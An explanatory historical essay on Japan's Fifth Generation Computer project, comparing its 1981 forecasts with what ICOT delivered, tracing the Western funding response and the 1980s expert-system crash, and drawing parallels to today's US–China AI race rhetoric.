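# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project as a Lesson for AI Forecasting

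## What did the Fifth Generation project forecast, and what did it deliver?

The Japanese government ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems research project from 1982 to 1993, with a smaller follow-on until 1995, and funded it through its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). The project aimed to build a computer that could reason from stored knowledge and that people could talk to in everyday language. Computers at the time mostly calculated and sorted records. The name followed four earlier generations of hardware, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips with very large numbers of components. The plan alarmed Western governments and companies. By 1993 the project had working parallel computers, in which hundreds of processors share one job, and a body of software for them, but no machine that could hold a conversation. People now cite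 the project as a warning about AI hype.

Planning began in 1979, after MITI asked JIPDEC, a non-profit that promoted computing in Japan, to work out what computers the country would need in the 1990s. JIPDEC formed a committee under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor at the University of Tokyo, with members from universities, government laboratories and firms such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leading researchers, wrote in an official history that there were well over a hundred meetings; Kahaner (1993) excerpted that history in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. JIPDEC published the committee's proposals in its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), and MITI presented the plan to foreign researchers at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The following year, MITI and the companies founded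 the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project, with Kazuhiro Fuchi as director. ICOT started with 40 researchers on loan from industry, according to Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*.

### Expert systems and logic programming

The planners drew heavily on expert systems, then the most promising kind of AI. To build one, programmers interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor who treated blood infections, and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as a few hundred rules of the form "if these findings hold, conclude this". The program chained these rules together to reach a conclusion. Expert systems did well on narrow tasks but couldn't handle anything outside them. The Japanese planners wanted to use many more rules, chain them much faster, and add a front end that could interpret speech, pictures and everyday Japanese.

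The planners chose logic programming to write all this. A logic program is a set of statements, and running it means proving something from them. The first line below is a rule in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, and the second is an inference from that rule.

```
can_travel(A, C) :- train(A, B), train(B, C).
train(tokyo, kyoto), train(kyoto, nara)  =>  can_travel(tokyo, nara)
```

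The rule means that you can travel from A to C if a train runs from A to B and another from B to C. If the program also lists a train from Tokyo to Nagano, a search for a route from Tokyo to Nara may try Nagano first, find no train onward to Nara, then go back and try Kyoto. This is called backtracking, and it turned out to matter a good deal. Prolog does it automatically, so the programmer doesn't have to write the search.

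### The forecasts of 1981

The engineering targets were the most exact. The committee measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is a single step of the kind just shown. It estimated that existing machines ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS and called for 100 million to 1 billion, at least a thousandfold increase. The speed was to come from about 1,000 processors working in parallel. ICOT had ten years to meet these targets: three for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype.

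The committee also set targets for applications. It wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would be 90% accurate, leave the remaining 10% to human editors, and cost at most 30% as much as human translation. It also wanted a dictation typewriter with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a question-answering system with at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, and a program that played Go at amateur grade 1, the level of a good club player. The committee set intermediate targets as well, such as a 5,000-word translation aid and a much weaker Go player.

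Popular accounts from the 1980s add a goal of 95% accuracy on continuous speech. That number appears nowhere in the preliminary report, so it is a poor basis for criticizing the committee. The report does include the 90% goal for translation, but it does not specify whether that means 90% of words, sentences, or documents. A system could reach 90% on words and still be useless on documents, so this is a weak forecast whether or not it came true.

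Other promises had no numbers. JIPDEC expected robots in the 1990s to work in fishing, forestry and nursing, and thought that computers might make farming productive enough for Japan to feed itself. The best-known promise comes from the keynote that Moto-oka (1981) printed in the conference proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*. Gaines quotes it as "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". JIPDEC's own printing has almost the same sentence, but with "approach" instead of "match". The difference may only be a translator's choice, but a promise to match human intelligence is easier to break, because almost any improvement counts as approaching it. People went on to quote the version with "match".

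The numbers rested on a theory about why AI had progressed slowly. The committee admitted that research on machine translation had faded after proving too hard, and that language programs still coped only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects. It blamed researchers who lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, the labour of entering data, and, above all, computers designed for arithmetic. If that was right, a machine built for fast inference should have made the other problems easier to solve. The project was partly an expensive test of this idea, and the planners knew it could fail. They wrote that spotting a dead end early was as important as a success.

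### Why ICOT moved away from Prolog

ICOT started with Prolog and soon found that backtracking and parallel processing were hard to combine. Suppose a program is planning a trip, and one processor chooses Nagano and sends that choice to fifty others, which start booking hotels there. If the first processor then backtracks and chooses Kyoto, all fifty have to undo their work and anything they have passed on. Furukawa called the lack of concurrency (support for many processes that run at once and exchange results) a serious problem inherent to Prolog.

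The solution came from abroad, where Keith Clark and Steve Gregory had designed the Relational Language and Ehud Shapiro had designed Concurrent Prolog. Both are logic languages that use "committed choice". Each rule begins with a test, called a guard. When several rules could apply, the program picks one whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the others. Processors therefore never have to retract a result, so they can pass each one on as soon as they have it. Kazunori Ueda at ICOT designed a simpler language based on this idea, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), and ICOT built its main working language, KL1, on GHC.

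KL1 gave up Prolog's automatic search. Once a KL1 program looking for a route has committed to Nagano, it does not go back to try Kyoto, so it fails even though a route exists. Programmers can still write a search in KL1, but they have to spell it out themselves. Furukawa thought GHC, the language KL1 was based on, was the project's most important achievement, and as a way to run parallel machines it probably was. But the 1981 plan had been for one language to connect human knowledge to parallel hardware, and KL1 was well suited only to the hardware. It was good for describing many processes that send each other messages, but worse than Prolog for stating what you know and asking what follows.

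### The machines and the software

The early hardware arrived more or less on time. Gaines reports a plan to have a sequential machine, which takes one step at a time, running at 30,000 LIPS in December 1983. ICOT had such a machine, called PSI, running at about that speed by 1984. The goal was modest, since 30,000 LIPS lies within the range the committee had already given for existing computers. PSI was mainly useful as a workstation on which ICOT could write its other software, including an operating system in an extended form of Prolog.

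ICOT had scheduled its first parallel machine for late 1984. The big step was a 64-processor machine that ICOT demonstrated in 1989 at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Chicago. According to ICOT's own description, *Multi-PSI*, the designers reused PSI's processor and had to develop only the network controller from scratch.

The five final designs that followed were called Parallel Inference Machines, or PIMs. ICOT's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives a maximum of 512 processors for the largest, PIM/p, and 256 for PIM/m. The "about 1,000 processors in total" in ICOT's *Achievements of the FGCS Project* is the combined count for several machines. ICOT's *What is PIM?* lists speeds of 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second for each processor and about 250 million for a full PIM/p.

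Whether that meets the target depends on what a reduction is. In KL1, it is one step in which the machine picks a rule, commits to it, and replaces the current question with the ones that follow from the rule. The machine keeps no records for backtracking, so a reduction takes less work than a Prolog inference. ICOT also measured the speed on "append", a tiny program that joins two lists, and seems to have calculated the total by multiplying one processor's speed by the number of processors. By ICOT's conversion, 250 million reductions per second came to 3.6 billion ordinary instructions per second, or about 14 per reduction. The committee in 1981 had allowed 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference. Some of this gap comes from good engineering, because ICOT gave its processors special instructions for the purpose, and some comes from counting reductions instead of inferences.

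In 1992, ICOT asked Sten-Åke Tärnlund, a Swedish logic-programming researcher, for an evaluation. In his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, he wrote that the project's LIPS figures "may not quite be the original LIPS", but still held that the project had more than reached its target. PIM/p seems to have passed the lower end of the target range. The upper end had not been reached by 1993, when Furukawa expected a large cabinet to reach 1 billion LIPS around the year 2000.

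| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential machine | 30,000 LIPS in December 1983 | PSI, about that speed by 1984 |
| First parallel machine | Late 1984 | 64-processor Multi-PSI on show in 1989 |
| Processors in the final prototype | About 1,000 | Up to 512 (PIM/p) and 256 (PIM/m) |
| Speed of the final prototype | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | About 250 million reductions per second on list-joining (PIM/p) |
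| Translation | 100,000 words, 90% accuracy | No such system |
| Speech typewriter | 10,000 words | No such system |
| Question answering | 5,000 words, 10,000 rules | DUALS, an experimental program for understanding language |
| Go | Amateur grade 1 | Missed; no Go program of the early 1990s came close |
| Reasoning software | Programs that solve problems from stored knowledge | Theorem provers, legal reasoning, chip design aids |

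The project did produce software, though not what the public had expected. Furukawa's list of parallel applications includes computer-aided design, theorem proving, genetic analysis, language processing and legal reasoning, but no dictation machine or translator. One theorem prover, MGTP, settled some open questions about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables where each element occurs once in every row and column. However, the larger KL1 programs that ICOT gave away ran only on ICOT's own machines, and the two-year follow-on project existed largely to move KL1 to ordinary Unix computers.

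Inference did get much faster, by a factor of a thousand or more if one accepts the units, but speech and translation applications did not follow. That counts against the committee's theory that slow inference was holding AI back. Computing power may still have mattered, since both applications arrived decades later with other methods and far more of it.

### A narrower goal

The project's goals narrowed gradually. The 1981 plan had 26 research themes, from chip design to picture understanding. In an interview with Creative Computing (1984), Fuchi already played down spin-offs, saying, "The purpose of this project is to develop basic technology." From 1986, a separate body, the Japan Electronic Dictionary Research Institute, took on building large dictionaries. In 1989, Fuchi named parallel processing, rather than language comprehension, as the main aim. Looking back at the committee's original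 goals in 1993, Furukawa listed the new hardware and software technologies and the thousand-processor prototype, but left out translation, dictation and Go.

The decision to drop the translation and speech targets can be defended. The preliminary report did not bind the project, MITI had to negotiate funding with the Ministry of Finance every year, and the planners had said from the start that they would review the targets every three or four years. Researchers who never drop a goal are probably not learning much. Still, JIPDEC had put the translation and speech figures in a table of targets, and MITI had invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to hear about the plan. Anyone who scores the project only on processors and LIPS is therefore scoring the revised forecast rather than the original one.

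The project cost about 54 billion yen over eleven years: roughly 8 billion in the first stage, 22 billion in the second, 21 billion from 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion in the added final year. By Furukawa's account, all of it came from MITI. Dollar figures differ because the yen nearly doubled in value against the dollar in that time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives $416.54 million, which implies 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of about 250 yen, the same sum is about $217 million.

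### The verdicts of 1992 and 1993

The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the project was fizzling out, having missed many of its goals and produced little that Japan's computer makers wanted. "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless," Fuchi told the paper. He said critics at home and abroad now faulted ICOT for failing to achieve such grand goals.

The foreign researchers who wrote evaluations that same month were much kinder. Tärnlund ranked the work "on par with the best in the world". In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software together. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Clark (1992) expected the software to be the lasting legacy but was less sure about the PIMs, asking, "Did you really need to build five?" He suggested comparing them with ordinary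 hardware, which Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) did in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*.

These people came from logic programming and automated reasoning, and they knew the subject as well as anyone. Clark had co-designed one of the languages that led to GHC, and Tick (1992) disclosed in *ICOT Evaluation Report* having spent a year at ICOT on a visitor's grant. They were well placed to judge whether ICOT had done good logic programming, and they said it had. But their background also limits the value of their verdicts, because few of them had much reason to question whether logic programming could ever lead to computers that converse.

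Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford, had done much to spread the alarm about Japan in the United States with his 1983 book. His 1993 survey with Howard Shrobe credited ICOT for its parallel machines and software, but found that it had done little to advance expert systems or AI as such, and that the work on language had lapsed or moved elsewhere. JIPDEC, which had drawn up the targets, did not claim much more. Yuji Yamadori, one of its directors, wrote in 1993 that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

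## How did the West misread the Japanese threat, and does today's AI race repeat the error?

Ten years before his 1993 survey, Feigenbaum had argued that the same project could cost the United States its lead in computing and, with it, in much of industry. He made the case in a 1983 book with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, condensed it for the magazine Creative Computing, and Colin Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, reconstructed it from the book. The argument goes roughly like this:

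1. Knowledge is replacing land, labour and raw materials as the source of national wealth.
2. Machines that reason from stored knowledge will dominate computing by the 1990s and raise productivity everywhere, from fishing to management.
3. A small early lead in such machines will grow into a decisive one, because better knowledge helps a country design better products of every kind.
4. Japan, which has few natural resources to fall back on, has understood this and has a coherent national plan. The United States has none.
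5. Japan will therefore become the dominant industrial power unless America mounts a large, concentrated project of its own.

They thought even a partial success might give Japan an "unequivocal advantage" by the mid-1990s, and that the United States would end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

The claim about national wealth has held up fairly well. The argument first goes wrong when it moves from that claim to machines that reason from rules. Computing in the 1990s meant personal computers, office software and then the web, and expert systems were a small part of it. Nobody gained an early lead in reasoning machines, so nobody learned whether such a lead would keep growing. Japan had an institute, a timetable and a budget, but its plan covered only research, not products. The United States launched programmes of its own, so the prediction that it would decline without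 one was never properly tested. Still, American firms led the 1990s mostly through personal computers, software and the internet, which were not the aim of those programmes.

A careful reader could have spotted the weak step in 1983. In a review that year, Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, pointed out that the Japanese goals were nearly the same as those that AI founders Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had described as close at hand in 1958.

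### Why the alarm was believable

Japan's record made the argument plausible. MITI had funded and coordinated an earlier project on very dense chips, and Japanese firms went on to dominate the market for computer memory. Japanese cars and consumer electronics had beaten American ones too. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) recalls a US policy establishment "gripped by fear" that Japan would become the leading economic power. When the same ministry lined up many of the same companies behind a ten-year plan for computers, it was reasonable to think Japan could succeed again.

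But memory chips already existed and everyone knew what a good one looked like, so a country could win by making them more cheaply and with fewer defects. No one knew how to make a computer that could hold a conversation, and careful manufacturing doesn't help much with that. Chris Mead, who edited a newsletter on Japanese technology, told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 (*‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut*) that the Japanese government had mostly helped the country catch up, and that mistakes were natural now that it was trying to get out in front.

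Feigenbaum also had something to gain. The US military had cut its AI funding in the early 1970s, and Garvey thinks Feigenbaum concluded that a threat might bring the money back now that promises no longer could. In October 1981 he gave an invited talk at the Tokyo conference, where he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Then he went home and toured American computer science departments to warn them about it. In a 2007 interview he said that the book "definitely helped sell" the US military's response. But he may well have believed his warnings. He paid for the tour himself, and someone who had spent years on expert systems could easily believe that the first country to mass-produce them would win.

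Feigenbaum and McCorduck collected some of the best evidence against their own case. When they visited ICOT in August 1982, they found the 40 researchers at shared tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and a few terminals. Some of the researchers came from companies that expected the project to embarrass Japan and had sent staff only under pressure from MITI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a nation united behind a plan, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck treated it as a morale problem for ICOT's director to fix.

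The project's reported cost grew over time. The two authors put the government's planned share at about $450 million and expected companies to match or even double it, for a total of roughly $0.9 billion to $1.35 billion. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times described the project as a "multibillion-dollar effort" comparable to the moon landings. It actually cost at most $417 million, all of it public money.

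ICOT was not secretive either. Ewing Lusk, who co-hosted the 1989 demonstration at Argonne, told the newspaper that the Japanese were "completely open" and that all their results were in the research journals. A rival that publishes its results can still win, but American researchers could follow ICOT's work by reading the journals.

### What did Japan want?

Scholars disagree about the project's purpose. Carl Hewitt (2009), in *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems*, writes that MITI hoped to take over the computer industry, and Evan Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, also describes an effort to overtake the American industry. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, deny this. Industrial competitiveness "was never the goal", they write, and the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community.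 Garvey's longer history in the *Pacific Historical Review* is closer to their view, describing an open, international project with no plans for commercial technology.

Both sides deserve some suspicion. Hewitt invented a rival approach to parallel computing and had argued with logic programmers for years. Nakamura and Shibuya wrote after the project had failed to produce anything industry wanted, when it was convenient to say that serving industry had never been the goal. The planners' words, which Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote, partly support both views. They said the project would "provide our country with bargaining power" and fulfil Japan's "duty as an economic power" to invest in leading fields. "Never" is therefore too strong, though nothing in the plan amounted to a scheme for taking over a market.

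Pride was also a motive. Western critics accused Japan of copying, and Hewitt lists refuting them among MITI's goals. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought Fuchi despised the copycat stereotype and was almost on a personal campaign against it. Pride explains some choices that make little business sense. MITI bet on logic programming, which had mostly developed outside the United States, and ICOT published its findings, which could earn Japan credit for originality.

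Western governments should have paid more attention to whether Japan could succeed than to what it intended. Even if MITI did want to take over the computer industry, ICOT, a small institute staffed by people on loan, was unlikely to manage it in ten years. Hewitt notes that Japanese companies themselves refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products.

### What the West bought with its fear

Britain reacted before the book came out. A British mission attended the 1981 conference in Tokyo. Japan had invited Britain to join the project, but the mission preferred to imitate it at home. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom drew up what became the Alvey Programme. In the United States, 13 companies formed a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative,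 which Feigenbaum said his book had helped to sell. The European Community set up ESPRIT, a research programme for information technology.

| Programme | Who ran it | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project | MITI | 1982–1993 | $217–417 million |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| MCC | 13 US companies | From the early 1980s | Paid for by members |
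| Alvey Programme | British government | 1984–1990 | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | First five years | $1.5 billion |

Leaving out MCC, the Western programmes cost about $3 billion, seven to fourteen times what Japan spent. The comparison is rough because the Western programmes also covered chip-making and software engineering that had little to do with AI. Garvey argues that the size of the American budget inspired the even larger European one, so by then Western governments were partly racing each other. Japan didn't join in, and it spent less public money than Feigenbaum and McCorduck had expected at the start.

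DARPA's ambitions were as grand as Japan's. It failed to build a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a person, but it did produce a vehicle that steered itself using cameras and laser scanners, an approach that later driverless-car projects took up. It also produced DART, a program that planned military transport during the 1991 Gulf War. DART clearly worked, though the much-repeated estimate that by 1995 it had saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI research in thirty years may be generous.

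The other programmes are harder to judge. MCC housed Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense as rules, which later became a separate company. ESPRIT mostly paid firms and universities in different countries to do research together. Alvey was supposed to revive the British computer industry, but in 1990, the year it ended, Fujitsu bought most of ICL, Britain's main computer maker. Japanese competition was real, but it came through ordinary business. Garvey complains that the Americans who called the Japanese project a failure never held the Western ones to the same standard. He quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who said "We've got the money" to explain why they already considered the programme a success.

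The mistaken fear of Japan did lead to funding for some useful research. Governments probably spend too little on basic research in ordinary times, since everyone shares the benefits, and a false alarm can push spending in the right direction. But the alarm also affects what gets funded. In 1983 it favoured the methods Japan was betting on and the people who made the same promises as Japan. DARPA's clearest successes came from jobs with an obvious test, such as keeping a vehicle on a road or getting supplies to a port, and it could have funded those without the alarm over Japan.

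### The race with China

*"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) draws policy lessons from the Japanese episode for the United States and China. The closest parallel is in how Americans use a rival's plans at home. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that same year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is roughly human-level AI). He also told them that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

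The idea of an AI race caught on anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a congressional commission on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and that the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan the next year.

Feigenbaum wanted research money, while today's companies often want fewer rules as well. Transformer reports that opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the administration's plan, including when it asked for looser copyright limits on training data. Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by selling them. If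 people can use the race to justify whatever policy they already wanted, it probably adds little to the case for that policy.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks the race narrative is wrong as well as convenient. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that China is not racing to human-level AI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubt that such AI is close, its leaders have not made it a national target, and there is no sign of a Manhattan Project. The government mainly wants companies to use AI, which it hopes will move the economy beyond cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race is between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States constructed the race narrative almost entirely, and adds that China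 may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

However, published plans are limited evidence of what a government intends. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing human-level AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology". A country could also develop human-level AI without making it an official goal, by staying close behind whoever is in front.

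Some people think the AI race is real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between superpowers. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that China was running an illicit campaign to acquire American AI. He cited an estimate that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, took a middle position at the same hearing, saying that China was running several different AI races and that its policymakers cared more about those than about human-level AI.

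Nobody could have measured Japan's lag in months in 1983, because Japan had no product to compare. The comparison with the Fifth Generation project is weakest here. In a joint report in November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found Chinese models "already widely used across the American economy". These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of them. Airbnb runs Alibaba's models on servers in the United States, whereas hardly anyone outside ICOT could run its larger programs.

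The two chairs are also advocates. They want a national effort to build American open models, and they say much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which is a new form of the old charge of copying. Even if they are right, Airbnb still uses the Chinese models to answer its customers. Chinese companies make competitive AI, and comparing them with ICOT understates this. There is much less evidence that China is rushing to reach human-level AI first and so dominate permanently. People who claim this are interpreting a rival's plans about as loosely as Feigenbaum and McCorduck interpreted MITI's.

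The Japanese case can also make people complacent. In 2020 the Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that China seemed even less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had once seemed to dominate computers. They thought China couldn't produce fundamental innovations and that its challenge would fade. The United States still has the strongest models and may stay ahead, but China's challenge has not faded.

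Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes that forecast in *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024). He thinks the optimists and the alarmists both make the mistake of asking which country will invent the next breakthrough. He argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI most benefits the country that gets it into use across its whole economy. The United States pulled ahead of Britain and Germany after 1870 by spreading machine tools through almost every branch of industry, without needing to dominate the newest sectors.

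Japan fits the pattern. As Ding told EIG, a Washington think tank, Japan had world-leading consumer electronics firms but a much weaker services sector. Computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. If Ding is right, Feigenbaum and McCorduck could have been wrong even if ICOT had built everything it promised, because Japanese banks, shops and offices would still have had to put the machines to use.

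Ding saw a similar weakness in China in 2024. The country ranked 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States, and in 2018 American firms were more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing. These figures are getting old, and the Chinese government has since made adoption central to its AI policy, so the gap may have narrowed.

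His argument also makes the House report look odd. If adoption is what counts, Airbnb and DoorDash are doing what makes a country richer, using models they paid the developers nothing for. The chairs have reason to worry about dependence, since DoorDash thinks it could need six months to replace one model it has built into a larger system. But relying on a foreign supplier is a different problem from losing a race. A company can deal with much of that dependence by keeping a replacement ready.

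Japan's goal is more modest this time. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*, reported on November 25 that the government will declare its aim to become a leading AI nation behind the United States and China. It plans to invest heavily in automated driving and in AI that controls physical machines, which are closer to the industries that first frightened Americans.

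## Did the project cause the second AI winter and the collapse of AI hardware?

The second AI winter, a fall in funding for AI and confidence in it after unmet expectations, began in the late 1980s. Histories of it often mention the Fifth Generation project because both involved disappointment and computers built specially for AI. But the American market for such computers collapsed in 1987, five years before newspapers called the project a failure, so if the project helped cause the winter, it did so mainly by adding to the boom beforehand.

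### A boom built on rules

The boom owed a lot to one program. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) assembled its VAX computers to order from a long list of parts, and someone had to make sure the parts in each order would work together. DEC had tried and failed to automate this with a conventional program, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, so it brought in John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote an expert system called R1, which DEC renamed XCON. One of its rules might be to add a controller if an order included a disk drive but nothing to control it. By 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy.

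The best-known estimate of R1's savings is $40 million a year, which the blog post *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year* repeats. Middlesex University gives $25 million. Any estimate requires guessing what DEC would have spent without the program, but even the lower figure was enough to make other companies want an expert system.

Start-ups rushed to supply expert systems. Feigenbaum had already co-founded two of the leading suppliers, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, when he warned in 1983 that America might fall behind in the technology.

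Nobody knows exactly how big the industry became. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that it grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the period, Phillips (1999) found that even reputable magazines gave very different numbers for the same year. She puts actual revenue at around $400 million, whereas forecasters in 1986 had expected the market to reach between $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990. Russell and Norvig's figure also includes robots and vision systems, which may partly explain why it is higher than hers. "Billions" is probably too high for the business that collapsed.

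### The warning of 1984

Some researchers were worried well before the peak. At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published transcript, records his worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its autonomous vehicles didn't work, the Fifth Generation project would go nowhere, and Japan's government would immediately get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to hide that they were about AI. He said some people called this an "AI Winter", but he thought neither this scenario "nor even a milder version of it" was likely.

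The actual outcome was roughly a milder version of this. DARPA's vehicle did drive itself, and MITI kept funding ICOT's work until 1995. But many start-ups failed or shrank, and some of the work continued under other names. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* that companies kept automating decisions with rules in the 1990s but called it "business logic".

The other panelists disagreed about what would happen if expectations were too high. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was most afraid of big companies, which had set up AI groups whose members had in many cases learned the subject from a book. He predicted that when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, and research would lose its funding too. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among makers of AI machines and expert systems, but thought the government would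 keep up its funding and probably increase it. The shakeout happened, but DARPA did not keep up its funding.

John McDermott, who developed R1, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI. He thought they would learn what it could do and adjust. When someone in the audience asked which expert systems besides R1 had succeeded, he named several. But he couldn't say how much companies used the ones outside DEC or how much money they saved, so four years into a boom he had little evidence of their success.

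B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticized the belief that expert systems needed only more rules and faster machines. That belief was close to the theory behind the committee's 1981 plan, though he didn't direct his criticism at Japan in particular.

### The crash

The Lisp machine business was among the first to collapse. Most American AI researchers at the time programmed in Lisp, which ran slowly on the computers of the 1970s. Researchers at MIT therefore designed a computer for Lisp, and in 1980 people from their laboratory founded two companies to sell it, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). According to Phillips, the market for Lisp machines reached $200 million in 1986, of which Symbolics had 58%, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%.

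LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics survived longer, but its sales were already falling, as the figures in Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues' *Symbolics, Inc* make clear:

| Symbolics, fiscal year | Products | Training and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

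Product sales fell by 45% in two years. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Symbolics was laying off 160 people, 17% of its staff. It blamed AI software companies, which were hurriedly rewriting their tools in C. Because C ran on almost any computer, customers no longer needed a Lisp machine to use those tools. The four leading expert-system companies also lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

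Government funding also fell at about the same time. Jack Schwarz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut AI funding "deeply and brutally", in McCorduck's words. He wanted the agency to back the next major advance in computing, and he didn't think that would be AI. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, new AI spending under Strategic Computing ended in 1988, and Britain's Alvey Programme lost funding for its second phase. The American cuts hurt companies as well as universities, because DARPA's research budget had supported a large part of the AI market. Phillips thinks the companies could have survived on business customers alone, but they had grown by relying on the government and found it hard to change.

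Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its low point in about 1999. The winter was milder in universities. Grants became harder to get, but Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

### How much was Japan's fault?

What people said about ICOT in 1992 can't have caused American customers to stop buying Lisp machines in 1987. Symbolics's product sales were falling by fiscal 1987, when ICOT was in the middle of its second stage, and in 1989 the Los Angeles Times was still comparing the project to the moon landings.

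They might have lost faith in it earlier, though. Graylin and colleagues write that by the late 1980s it was clear that Japan was no closer than America to machines that think, and that the bubble the project had helped to inflate then burst. This may have influenced some officials. But Graylin and colleagues rank cheap workstations from Sun Microsystems first among the reasons for Symbolics's fall, and customers choosing between a Symbolics machine and a Sun had little reason to consider the Japanese project's progress.

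The project made the AI boom bigger but did not start it. John McDermott wrote R1 in 1978, and Symbolics, LMI, IntelliCorp and another leading expert-system company, Inference, all existed by 1980, before MITI presented its plan to the world in October 1981. Phillips writes that many American AI companies saw the project as a serious competitor. Alarm over Japan also helped win support for the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose $1 billion over ten years was large compared with the AI industry's annual sales, which were in the hundreds of millions.

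Some of the other government money had little to do with Japan. "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile-defence programme, paid for many expert systems, and the people building them bought Symbolics machines. Graylin and colleagues suggest that this spending was partly a hedge against Japanese AI, which seems doubtful because the programme was meant to stop Soviet missiles. They argue more convincingly that Symbolics could grow for years while charging too much and delivering late because the officials handing out the money didn't ask for cost-effective results.

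The expert systems would have disappointed people anyway. A program like R1 needs new rules whenever the company changes its products, and each new rule can interfere with old ones. According to Middlesex University, keeping R1 working took expensive rewriting, even at DEC, which had more experience with expert systems than almost any other company. Most buyers got a general-purpose kit and had to supply the knowledge themselves. The kits were often written in Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, and someone had to write software to connect them to the company's data, which was in systems written in other languages. Phillips concludes that companies put very few 1980s expert systems into use.

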